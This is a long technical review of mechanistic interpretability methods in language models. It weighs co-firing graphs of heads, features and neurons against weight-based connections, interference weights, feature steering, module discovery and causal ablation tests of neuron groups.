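The first problem is that when one head changes another's keys or values, it usually does so at an earlier token. For instance, one head may record at each token which token came before it, and a later head may use that record many tokens afterwards. A token-by-token correlation can miss this link because the two heads are active on different tokens. The structural measure adds up the paths through queries, keys and values, but only the path through queries has to connect activity at the same token.

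The structural measure also depends on the size of the weights. A head whose output weights are ten times as large as another head's has connections that are all ten times as strong for the same alignment of directions. It looks like a hub for the same reason that a frequently firing unit does in a graph of raw joint counts.

Dividing by the size of both matrices fixes this, but *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that even the normalised score did not reliably distinguish pairs of GPT-2 heads known to interact from random pairs. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, and the important signal may use only one of them. Suppose all 64 are equally strong, one exactly matches a direction the later head reads, and the rest of the alignment is random. The score for the whole head would be only about 8% above chance, while the score for the matching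 direction alone would be 28 times the chance level.

Merullo and colleagues therefore split each head's matrix into 64 components that each read one direction and write one. In an inhibition head, one component then matched a mover head five standard deviations better than the inhibition head's average component did. Starting from one known component, they recovered much of the indirect-object circuit without running the model. Deleting an inhibition head's best-matching component usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%. They found no clear signal in the path through keys that they tested, so the method would not fix every part of the structural measure.

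Redundancy between heads could further weaken the match between co-firing and the weights. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) traced the inputs of induction heads in a small two-layer transformer. These heads continue a pattern by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Three heads in the first layer supplied the signal they need, and each was enough on its own to give at least one strong induction head above-chance accuracy. When several heads can supply the same signal, the receiving head's activity doesn't have to follow any one of them closely.

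A near-zero κ is therefore good evidence that an edge in this co-firing graph does not identify a connection in the weights, but it is weak evidence that heads do not influence each other. The results from Llama and GPT-2 support the weaker claim that correlations between heads partly reflect shared components and learned roles.

### Communities found from weights alone

A more direct comparison would look for communities in the weights and check whether the co-firing communities contain the same heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, provides the first half of this. The study scores every pair of components in which one could pass information to the other through the residual stream, using

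C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

where W is the matrix with which one component writes to the stream and R is the matrix with which a later component reads from it. For two random orientations, the average of C² is exactly 1/d, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the stream. For GPT-2 small that gives a typical chance score of about 0.036. Randomly initialised models score at the chance level.

In trained models, 70% to 89% of head pairs were far from chance. Some were strongly aligned, and others overlapped less than random directions would. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, so even 70% would be over 6,600 pairs. A significant score is therefore not enough to identify the important connections, as with the z-scores of co-firing edges.

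The strongest pairs and the communities are more informative. Notably, the weights alone were enough to group all five induction heads in one community, along with two of the three mover heads in the indirect-object circuit. Switching off this community destroyed 94.7% of the model's in-context copying. Almost any group containing all five induction heads would have a large effect, because these heads were already known to do this copying.

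Wang and Li, Han and colleagues both analysed GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Directly comparing the communities they found, while controlling for each head's layer, would be a better test than κ of whether co-firing follows the connections in the model's weights.

### Interference weights between features

Researchers can calculate a virtual weight between each earlier learned feature and each later one. Most of these weights are not exactly zero, because superposition forces the features' directions to overlap.

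Suppose two layers of a model each have 16,384 features and the residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B. If all the feature directions had length 1 and pointed at random, a typical virtual weight would be about 0.02 in size. But there are 268 million pairs of features, so about 200 would have weights above 0.1 by chance. A list of the model's largest virtual weights could include many such pairs.

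In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) define interference weights as those that come from this crowding and do not help the model. They demonstrated the effect with small networks that had to reconstruct 100 features after passing them through 20 dimensions. When they trained two such networks from different random seeds, the useful weights were large in both, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

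Training can make the largest weights even more misleading. The researchers also used two sets of features, where features from one set never occurred with features from the other. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within them, and some were very large and negative. This is probably because overlap between two features causes errors only when at least one is active and the other gets the wrong value. A negative weight from an active feature to one that should be off causes no error, because the network sets negative values to zero. The network can therefore save space by giving features that never occur together strongly opposed directions.

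Co-firing counts are a natural way to find these weights. If two features never fire together, a positive weight between them has probably never contributed to the later feature's activity. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced a correction based on this in 2025, called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = V · E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

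V is the virtual weight, a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is the average over a corpus. The fraction is the earlier feature's average activation, weighted towards tokens where the later feature is more active. If the two features never fire together, the result is zero, however large V is.

The correction also makes the weights depend on the text again. *Circuit Insights* (2025) points out that TWERA can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the data used to count co-activations. In the earlier example, the "goal" feature fires in 38% of the paragraphs where the "referee" feature does. If activations are either 0 or 1, a virtual weight from "goal" to "referee" would be multiplied by 0.38. If football made up 0.1% of the text instead of 5%, the same weight would be multiplied by 0.10.

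Strong co-firing can also rank an unimportant weight highly. If a feature's average activation is 10 when the later feature fires, a weight of 0.05 gives a TWERA of 0.5, while a weight of 1 from a feature that averages 0.1 on the same tokens gives only 0.1. The smaller weight contributes more on average here, but the ranking now depends more on the activations than on the weights.

Inhibition is harder to handle. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two rarely or never fire together, and TWERA is close to zero exactly because the connection works. A researcher cannot distinguish such a weight from the harmless negative weights in the toy model by co-firing alone, and would need to remove the weight and see whether the later feature starts to fire.

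### Interference in a trained language model

The toy networks only reconstruct artificial features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on real text, with 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then calculated all 331 million virtual weights among tokens, positions, features and output scores, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

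They measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's output probabilities would change without the weight, in terms of KL divergence. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's prediction error when the weight is removed, so a negative value means that the weight does harm. For a weight *w* that leads directly to the score of one output token, effectiveness is

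½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where *s* is the activation of the source and *p* is the probability the model gives to that token. The formula explains how a large weight can be unimportant. If the source has an activation of 1, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of 0.000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, nearly 1,800 times as much.

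This happens when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After the token "IN", the correct next token is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" leads to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Other parts of the model almost always outweigh it, so it is only about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place.

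Some large weights are helpful, however. For example, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Across the whole model, Turner and colleagues found both helpful and harmful weights at every size. Almost all of the most effective weights were helpful, and in each category the most effective helpful weight had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

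Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 (a nat is about 1.44 bits of information). In a random sample of 7,765 weights, however, 47.6% were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of all the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but that is still about 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters. Discarding interference is therefore not enough to make even this tiny model easy to interpret.

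The results give some support to using co-firing as a filter. Turner and colleagues describe TWERA and a simpler version of it as proxies for effectiveness. They also report that expected attribution, calculated in a similar way, gives quite similar values. TWERA is also easier to calculate for large models than helpfulness, which requires a lot of data for each weight.

One of their examples is a mistake that co-firing would not correct. A feature that responds to line breaks in computer code has its largest positive weights from token positions, which suggests that it depends on position. But position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two effects almost cancel out. Because every token has a position, these inputs are active whenever the feature fires, so a co-firing filter would keep the misleading weights. The researchers found the cancellation only by adding up both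 paths.

The study also does not cover weights between features, which would correspond to edges in a co-firing graph. Its one-layer model has only one set of MLP features, so no feature feeds into a later one. The experiment covers only weights from tokens to features and from features to outputs.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested co-firing as a filter by itself in a toy network with 128 inputs and 128 outputs. It ranked the network's virtual weights by several measures, including how often the two units connected by a weight were active together. It then removed all but the highest-ranked weights at once and measured the error. A method that learned the ranking did best, and at some settings the reduced network was more accurate than the full one. The other measures, including co-firing, did much worse at separating useful weights from interference. Co-firing is therefore more useful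 alongside the weights than as a replacement for them.

### Using weights and co-firing together

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines evidence from co-firing and from the weights in one score. It splits a model's weight matrices into small components. The score for a pair of components is how strongly they are active on the same data, multiplied by how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. The paper uses this score to rank candidate connections when studying the indirect-object circuit.

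A single score is convenient for searching, but it doesn't show why a pair scored as it did. An alignment of 0.5 with a joint activity of 0.02 gives 0.01, and so does an alignment of 0.01 with a joint activity of 1. The first pair has a strong connection but rarely fires together on the text, while the second fires together constantly with almost no direct connection. Reporting alignment and joint activity separately distinguishes these cases.

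| Direct weight | Units often fire together | Units rarely or never fire together |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | drive is plausible, but so is an unchanged copy of one direction | interference, inhibition, or text that doesn't use the connection |
| Close to chance | shared text, common work, or a path through other units | no evidence of a connection |

Researchers can therefore use the weights to find edges in a co-firing graph that have no direct path behind them, and use co-firing to find paths in the weights that the model doesn't seem to use. Both corrections are incomplete. For example, the chain of "panic" features in GPT-2 would probably pass both tests, although it seems to show storage rather than computation.

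Requiring a strong weight for every edge would also remove pairs of units that work on the same task without being connected. The weights can still provide evidence of this shared work if researchers compare what the two units write instead of looking for a path between them. For example, if two neurons in the same layer both write in directions that raise the score of "Mary", switching both off should lower the probability of that name.

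## Switching groups of co-firing features off and on

If the features in a co-firing group work together, switching the whole group off should change the model's answer, and switching on a different group should change it in a predictable way. Deng and colleagues did both in Gemma 2 2B, and at best their interventions produced the intended new answer 98% of the time. The steering clearly works, but it is much less clear that it works because the features were grouped using the co-firing graph.

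### From a prompt to a component

Each graph comes from a single short prompt. A typical one gives three solved examples, for Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, and ends with "The capital city of China is". The procedure has four steps:

1. In each layer, keep every SAE feature that ranks among the five most active at some token of the prompt.
2. Correlate the features' activations across the tokens, and join two features in neighbouring layers if the correlation is above 0.9.
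3. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, since these fire in many unrelated contexts.
4. Split what is left into connected components, set each component's features to zero in turn, and measure how far the next-token probabilities move (the KL divergence).

Usually only two or three components per prompt had a large effect. With every component on, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97% for the China prompt. With one component switched off, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (10%), so it still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. With a different component switched off instead, the top answers were "the", "China" and "Beijing", all at 12% or less. Deng and colleagues call the first kind of component a concept and the second a relation.

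To steer the model, they switched off a component that belonged to the prompt and amplified one from a different prompt, raising each feature's activation by a fixed share of its maximum. They tested this on questions without solved examples. The tasks covered 10 countries (capital, currency and language), 11 English words (translation into Spanish, French and German) and 8 verbs (synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalisation and first letter).

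| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The near misses are often as informative as the successes. When the researchers asked about China's language and amplified the Nigeria component, the model answered "English", and its next most likely answers were Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, which are also spoken in Nigeria. When they steered from "fish" to "here" in Spanish and German, it produced the word for "sea". Results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

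A few of the successes don't require steering, because some countries share the same answer. France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the answer key lists English as the language of Nigeria, the UK and the US. An unmodified model would therefore score 12 out of 270, or about 4%, on changing the country.

A bigger problem with the verb scores is that most of the successes do not depend on the target verb's component. When the researchers tested different amplification strengths, up to 16% of the double changes counted as successes even with the target verb left at zero, compared with 19% at the best setting. The same check supports the translation result, where amplifying the target word raised success from 1% to 64%.

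Steering to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense almost never worked, with average success rates between 0% and about 3%. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because these components have no fixed set of words to promote, unlike a component for capital cities. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They removed single features from Gemma 2 2B and recorded which output scores changed. For features involved in copying and rule-following, the changes mostly pointed in different directions from prompt to prompt, so amplifying such a feature has no consistent effect on the answer.

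### One word is enough for a perfect correlation

Step 2 has a serious weakness. The China prompt has only about 32 tokens, and "China" is one of them. Suppose two features fire on that token and nowhere else in the prompt, one with an activation of 3 and the other with 50. Their activations across the prompt are then

x = (0, …, 0, 3, 0) and y = (0, …, 0, 50, 0)

Each list is a multiple of the other, so their Pearson correlation is exactly 1. It would be 1 for any two features that fire only there, whatever they do and whether or not they are connected.

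The correlation of 1 here is weak evidence, because it rests on the two features firing together on a single token. If one feature's activations were shuffled at random among the 32 tokens, they would land on the other's token one time in 32. That gives a p-value of 0.03 for this pair, and a prompt can supply thousands of pairs.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so the word "China" can contribute up to 130 features to the graph, five per layer. If all of them fire only on that word and pass the 1% filter, every pair in neighbouring layers gets an edge, which gives 625 edges and a single component from the first layer to the last. The cut-off of 0.9 also allows slightly less selective features. A feature that fires at 10 on "China" and at 4 on the next token still correlates at 0.93 with one that fires on "China" alone.

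A component could therefore be little more than a list of the features active at one word. This would explain why the China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and why 8 of the 10 country components begin in the first layer, where the model has done little beyond encoding the word.

The solved examples help filter out features that are too general. A feature for countries in general would also fire on "Peru" and "Saudi Arabia", so it would not correlate at 0.9 with a feature for China. The remaining features are fairly specific to China, which is probably why amplifying them works. But one could find nearly the same features without a graph, by taking the rare features that fire on a given word and on no other word in the prompt.

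Relation components are harder to get by accident. The phrase "capital city" occurs four times in the prompt, and a feature that fires equally on all four occurrences correlates at only 0.85 with one that fires on only three. But the four sentences containing the phrase are nearly identical, so the agreement could easily come from the text.

It would help to use a larger sample of text, with many different countries and many different sentences about China. Two features that happen to fire together on one word of one prompt would mostly fire separately across such a sample.

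### Choosing components by their effects

A prompt yields many groups of co-firing features, or components, most of which hardly affect the output. Deng and colleagues partly hand-picked the ones they tested, rather than relying on co-firing alone. For country facts, they switched components off and selected those that changed the answer in the most orderly way. For the other two tasks, no single component was enough, so they merged several influential ones. For verbs, they also kept a separate version for each combination of verb and operation, because these steered the model best.

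The researchers had good reason not to rely on the features' descriptions, because none of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for "beautiful" included features about Scotland. But if researchers select a group because removing it has a large effect, that effect is no longer evidence that co-firing finds such groups. The steering results are more independent, since they come from differently worded questions and involve amplifying features as well as removing them.

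The researchers also chose the amplification strength that gave the highest success rate on the same questions they reported. This matters little for changing the relation in country facts, where success stayed at 85% or more for every strength from 0.35 to 0.55. For changing the country, it matters more:

| Share of maximum activation added | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
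| Success | 87% | 96% | 84% | 54% | 22% |

Choosing the strength on half of the countries and testing it on the other half would show how much of the 96% depends on this tuning.

### Missing comparison groups

In the first of two comparisons, Deng and colleagues steered with only the most influential feature of each component. For country facts, this worked in 83% of cases for the concept, 83% for the relation and 75% for both, compared with 96%, 93% and 90% for whole components. They conclude that the model spreads a concept over many features.

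In the second, they switched off components from one task and tested the model on the others. Switching off the components for country facts left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Switching off the components for verbs lowered accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation, so it did more damage to the other tasks.

They report no comparison with random groups of equal size, which would show how much any intervention of that size disturbs the model. They also report no comparison with equally large groups of features that fire on the same token but have no edges between them, which would show whether the graph gives any information beyond a list of the features active at "China".

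Hoang and colleagues did run the random comparison in the same model, for a different kind of group. Their features came from a single layer and were active at the last token of nearly every prompt in a task. They compared switching off each group with switching off 20 random groups of the same size, whose features were active about as often and as strongly. In one task, the model had to find which words in a list had a label attached earlier in the prompt. Switching off the chosen group of nine features cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while switching off the random groups cut it to 94% on average. The chosen group lowered accuracy more than the average random group in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though in one case only to 96%, against 98% for the random groups.

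This is good evidence that the features matter for the tasks, but Hoang and colleagues never drew a graph. They required each feature to be active on at least 90% of the examples, so any two features in a group fire together on at least 80%. A group chosen this way can clearly beat random groups without any evidence that its members are connected. Deng and colleagues' components would probably also beat random groups, but that would not show whether the edges reflect the model's internal organisation.

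Comparing groups with single features is also difficult because amplifying more features pushes the model harder. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, addressed this in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They compared subtracting the directions of three features at once with subtracting either a single feature or random directions at about twice the strength, so that all three interventions distorted the residual stream equally. Subtracting the three features turned 7 of 72 answers into placeholder text, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions. The effect therefore depends on which directions are subtracted, as well as how strongly. But the affected answers included a recipe for tomato soup, although the features were supposed to concern philosophy, wonder and the model's disclaimers about being an AI.

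Successful steering doesn't establish that the SAE found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs could change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. SAEs with partly random weights scored 0.73, and fully trained ones scored 0.72.

### Steering does not test the edges

Deng and colleagues' interventions act on a set of features, and the edges only determine which features are in it. Redrawing the edges in the China component at random would not change the steering results, as long as the same features stayed connected. The success rates are therefore evidence that the group carries information about China that the model uses when it answers, but not that one feature in the group causes another to fire.

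In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested such links by ablating features in Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs from the same release. They matched each feature to the earlier feature with the most similar direction. Removing this match switched off the later feature much more often than removing a feature picked at random from the five most similar. So the model has real links between its layers, which researchers can test one at a time.

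Many of these links probably just carry a signal forward. Laptev and colleagues found that after layer 18, fewer new features appear and most features carry over from the previous layer. Deng and colleagues' relation components for country facts and translation lie mostly in the last quarter to half of the layers, so they overlap heavily with these later layers. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) finds that the residual stream changes less from one layer to the next in larger models.

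*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) found that in Gemma 2 9B, adding the direction of a layer 28 feature to the residual stream in earlier layers steered the model about as well as adding it in layer 28. The paper concludes that similar features in neighbouring layers work because they all add the same pattern to the stream.

This could also explain why whole components beat single features. If a component contained the same direction in each of 20 layers, raising each copy by 10% of its maximum would add up to twice the maximum, while a single feature at the same setting would add only 10%. The gap between 83% and 96% could then come from a larger total increase rather than from a concept spread over many different features. Tuning the strength separately for the single feature would help to settle this.

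The results with transcoders fit this explanation. A transcoder's features describe what an MLP adds to the stream, so they should contain fewer copies of a signal already in it. When Deng and colleagues applied their method to transcoders, they changed the target language of a translation in only about 27% of cases, compared with 98% using SAEs. However, they also had to lower the correlation cut-off to 0.7 and skip the 1% filter, and the transcoders' error may explain part of the gap.

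Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete things early and abstract relations later, but the location of the components could also have a simpler explanation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2. Those in the first half of the model mostly reflected the input and had almost no direct effect on the output, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. A country is a word in the prompt, whereas a relation determines what kind of word should come next, so country features should appear early and relation features late even if neither belonged to a module.

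### Modules that cover every neuron

Deng and colleagues look for small groups in one prompt at a time. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, instead divide all the neurons of a model into 5 to 20 modules. They worked with three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and sorted neurons and sample texts at the same time, so that each module consists of some neurons and the texts that activate them most. The division should maximise

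L = A · B, with B = K / Σ 1 / (u_k · s_k)

where A is the average activation of neurons on the texts in their own module, K is the number of modules, and u_k and s_k are the numbers of neurons and texts in module *k*. The factor B penalises very small modules. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering, then moves one neuron or text at a time to wherever L is highest, until nothing moves.

The modules have sensible topics, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With 20 modules instead of 10, writing splits into creative, formal and professional writing. But "decoupled" describes a rule of the method as much as a finding, because the method assigns each neuron to exactly one module, even if the neuron helps with both mathematics and programming.

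Yu and colleagues compared their algorithm with five standard clustering methods. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached an L of 25.2, compared with 16.9 for the best of the others. This is a weak test, since only their algorithm was designed to maximise L. They also show that each module's neurons are most active on its own texts, which is the pattern the algorithm was designed to find.

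Their other test is fairer. They described each text by the average activity of each of the ten modules and trained a simple classifier to predict the text's category from these averages. It was right 75.4% of the time on new texts, compared with 73.4% for the best standard method. The improvement is small, and they didn't compare the modules with random groups of neurons. The averages of ten random groups might also predict the category fairly well.

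Even a large improvement would show only that the modules respond to different kinds of text. No module is switched off in the main experiments, so they don't show whether the model uses the "mathematics" neurons to do mathematics. The label "mathematics" would be better justified if removing these neurons hurt the model's arithmetic much more than removing equally active neurons from the same layers.

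### Fine-tuning a community

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, did compare their groups with random ones of equal size. Their modules are whole weight matrices, such as the query matrix of one layer, in Llama 2 and two related chat models. The edges between them are very indirect:

1. GPT-3.5 listed which of 53 cognitive skills, such as planning or working memory, the questions in 174 multiple-choice data sets require.
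2. The researchers pruned the model separately for each data set, removing the weights that seemed to matter least, and recorded what share of each module survived.
3. They combined the two tables, which gave each module a score for each skill.
4. The edge between two modules is the sum, over all skills, of the product of their scores.

This is a one-mode projection, with skills in place of prompts. No score can be negative, so almost every pair of modules gets some weight, and Bhandari and colleagues had to thin the network before looking for communities. The communities differ significantly in their skills (p < 0.05), but this is weak evidence because the edges were made from the skill scores. When the researchers grouped the skills instead of the modules, the groups matched the standard categories of cognitive science barely better than chance.

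They then tested the communities by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on data sets that matched a community's skills. They trained only the community, the same number of randomly chosen modules, or all the modules. Training the community changed its weights the most, but accuracy was not clearly better than with random modules. Training all the modules gave the highest accuracy.

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the models' skills are spread widely rather than concentrated in specialised regions. They may be right, but fine-tuning tests where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs it. A community could be essential for planning even if fine-tuning it improves planning no more than fine-tuning other modules. The random modules were also similar to the ones they replaced, since each was the same type of matrix, usually one or two layers away. The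 result is therefore stronger evidence against the exact membership of the communities than against specialisation by depth.

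## A test of neuron groups on ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues tested neuron groups more directly than fine-tuning does. In a study that Goodfire released in November 2026, they removed each of thousands of groups in Llama-3.1-8B, then kept the group and removed everything around it. Their groups came from millions of ordinary prompts, whereas Deng and colleagues built each graph from a single prompt.

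### How the groups formed

Half of the 10 million prompts came from FineWeb-Edu, and the rest came equally from Wikipedia and FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The researchers added about 470,000 prompts for behaviours that they expected to depend on few neurons, such as code syntax and the grammar of other languages. For each prompt they took the model's most probable next token ŷ and scored every neuron at the last position:

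a = | h · ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where *h* is the neuron's activation. The score estimates how much the log probability of ŷ would change if *h* fell to zero. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. One with an activation of 20 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.02, so it is ten times as active but matters far less to the prediction.

As a check, the researchers looked for 28 neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had identified as helping the model add. On addition prompts, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, they included 14 of the 15 relevant ones. Forty neurons chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would usually include none.

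The graph joins two neurons only if they appear together in the top five of their layers on at least five prompts, with a z-score of at least 8. The z-score becomes the edge's weight. The graph leaves out the last two layers, where influence seemed less concentrated in a few neurons.

The Leiden algorithm then looks for groups, but it does not maximise modularity here. It uses the constant Potts model, which Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011), in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection*, introduced. In its simplest form, the algorithm maximises

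Q = Σ (w_ij − γ)

over all pairs inside the same group, where w_ij is the edge weight (zero if there is no edge) and γ is the resolution. Suppose neuron A has edges of weight 300 to B and C, which have no edge to each other. At γ = 128, keeping all three together gives 600 − 384 = 216, the best possible score. At γ = 256 the trio scores −168 and a single pair scores 44, so one neuron has to leave.

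This rule suits a search for very small groups. Traag and colleagues describe a ring of fully connected clusters, with one link between each pair of neighbours. If each cluster has six nodes, modularity starts to merge neighbouring clusters once the ring has more than 32 clusters, because the graph is large. Under the constant Potts model, the size of the ring doesn't affect whether clusters merge.

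Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six resolutions from 32 to 1,024 and pooled the groups that had 128 neurons or fewer. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which were in the top five of their layer on more than 20% of prompts.

### Necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity

The researchers tested each group on new prompts, setting neurons to zero at the last token and measuring the KL divergence from the original prediction. Each test covers a set of layers S in which the group has neurons:

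- *Necessity*: remove the group's neurons in S. The KL divergence must be at least 0.7.
- *Sufficiency*: remove all the other MLP neurons in S, except the always-on ones. The KL divergence must be at most 0.2.
- *Layer necessity*: remove the group as well, leaving only the always-on neurons in S. The KL divergence must be at least 0.7.

If the model gives a token a probability of 100%, lowering it to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.69, and lowering it to 82% gives 0.20. So the prediction must change a lot without the group but stay nearly the same with only the group. The layer test excludes cases where those layers hardly affect the prediction, since any group would then look sufficient.

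A prompt counts as "explained" if one group passes all three tests on the same layers. This happened for 10.3% of the held-out prompts, or about 910,000 of 8.9 million.

| Requirement | Held-out prompts explained |
|---|---|
| at least one layer, up to 128 neurons | 10.3% |
| at least four layers | 8.7% |
| at least twelve layers | 3.3% |
| at least one layer, up to 16 neurons | 6.7% |
| at least eight layers, up to 16 neurons | 2.5% |
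| at least one layer, groups from γ = 256 only | 5.7% |

"Explained" overstates the result, because the attention heads, the other layers and all earlier tokens keep working normally. The group accounts only for the part of the prediction that some MLP layers contribute at one position. Each prompt also has many chances to pass, because the researchers tried many groups and many sets of layers. A group with neurons in 12 layers has 78 unbroken stretches of its layer list to test.

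Coverage was almost the same on the prompts used to build the groups as on the held-out ones (10.2%), so the groups are not specific to the prompts they were built from. But they leave nearly 90% of prompts unexplained. Many predictions may need more neurons, since inneratom-ai found that larger models without mixture-of-experts layers need more neurons on each token.

Arora and colleagues ran related tests on the same model, but for a behaviour that they chose in advance, the agreement of verbs with their subjects. Their measure of sufficiency, called faithfulness, is

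(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where *m* is the model's preference for the correct verb form, M is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with every tested neuron ablated. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every neuron ablated and 3.65 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. Their measure of necessity, completeness, uses the same formula after removing the circuit, and should be close to zero.

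About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both. This test is broader in that it ablates neurons throughout the model and at every token. But it covers only four sentence templates and two verb forms, while Shilov and colleagues compare the whole probability distribution on ordinary text.

### Six neurons and the word "an"

After "an", the best-studied group promotes words that start with a vowel. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in the article "an". This shows that the group is specific to the article, but not that it matters whenever "an" appears. The researchers therefore tested the group's six neurons in layers 2 to 14 on 8,000 other prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed the tests on them.

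Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of just 0.053. For example, the intact model completes "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential" at 75% probability, but without the six neurons its top answer is "crucial", at 33%.

Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is an easy comparison, since most neurons hardly influence any given prediction. A harder test would compare the group with six other neurons that rank just as high on the same prompts.

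Oddly, removing everything in the six layers except the always-on neurons did less damage (3.15) than removing only the group's six neurons (4.99). Some of the other neurons in those layers probably raise the probability of words that don't fit after "an", and the group normally outweighs their effect.

Each member is in a different layer. To see how the members work together, the researchers tested all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts. They removed the other MLP neurons in the six layers, except the always-on ones.

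| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| all except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| layer 14 | 0.68 |
| all except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The layer 14 neuron is the strongest, but the other five can replace it. If the earlier neurons worked only by driving it, removing it would destroy their effect. It also does most of the job without them, so it can fire without their input. The edges in this group therefore mark common work (the second of the four readings) rather than drive (the first).

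The layer 5 neuron could still drive the layer 14 neuron to some extent. Adding the layer 5 neuron to the layer 14 neuron lowers the KL divergence from 0.68 to 0.07, and it could do this by making the layer 14 neuron more active or by contributing separately. Measuring the layer 14 neuron's activation with and without the layer 5 neuron would distinguish these possibilities.

The group that lowers the probability of "fraction" is a simpler case. Both of its neurons are in layer 29, so neither can cause the other to fire. Removing them raises the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%.

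Another group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, such as a file name, is not redundant. It has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, and removing one of those in layer 23 raises the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That neuron is in the group's earliest layer, so it may drive some of the others, or it may do most of the copying itself. The KL divergence of the output can't distinguish between these two explanations.

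Redundancy also appears in work that doesn't use co-firing graphs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### Attribution compared with activation

The "an" result supports edges based on attribution, but most co-firing graphs use activation. Shilov and colleagues compared the two in a separate run with about a million prompts. They picked the top five neurons per layer using eight different scores and applied the same causal tests to the resulting groups. They also tested a shuffled version of the attribution groups.

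| How the researchers ranked neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| standardised activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.04% |
| activation × gradient of the actual next token | 8.88% |
| activation × gradient of the gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| gradient of the top prediction, without activation | 6.31% |
| *shuffled attribution groups* | 2.91% |
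| activation × length of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| activation | 2.72% |
| standardised activation | 2.53% |

The test counts against plain co-firing. Groups of neurons that were highly active together explained less than a third as many prompts as the attribution groups, and slightly fewer than the shuffled groups. Standardising the activations or allowing for how strongly each neuron writes to the residual stream made little difference. All five scores that used a gradient did much better, including the one that ignored how active the neurons were.

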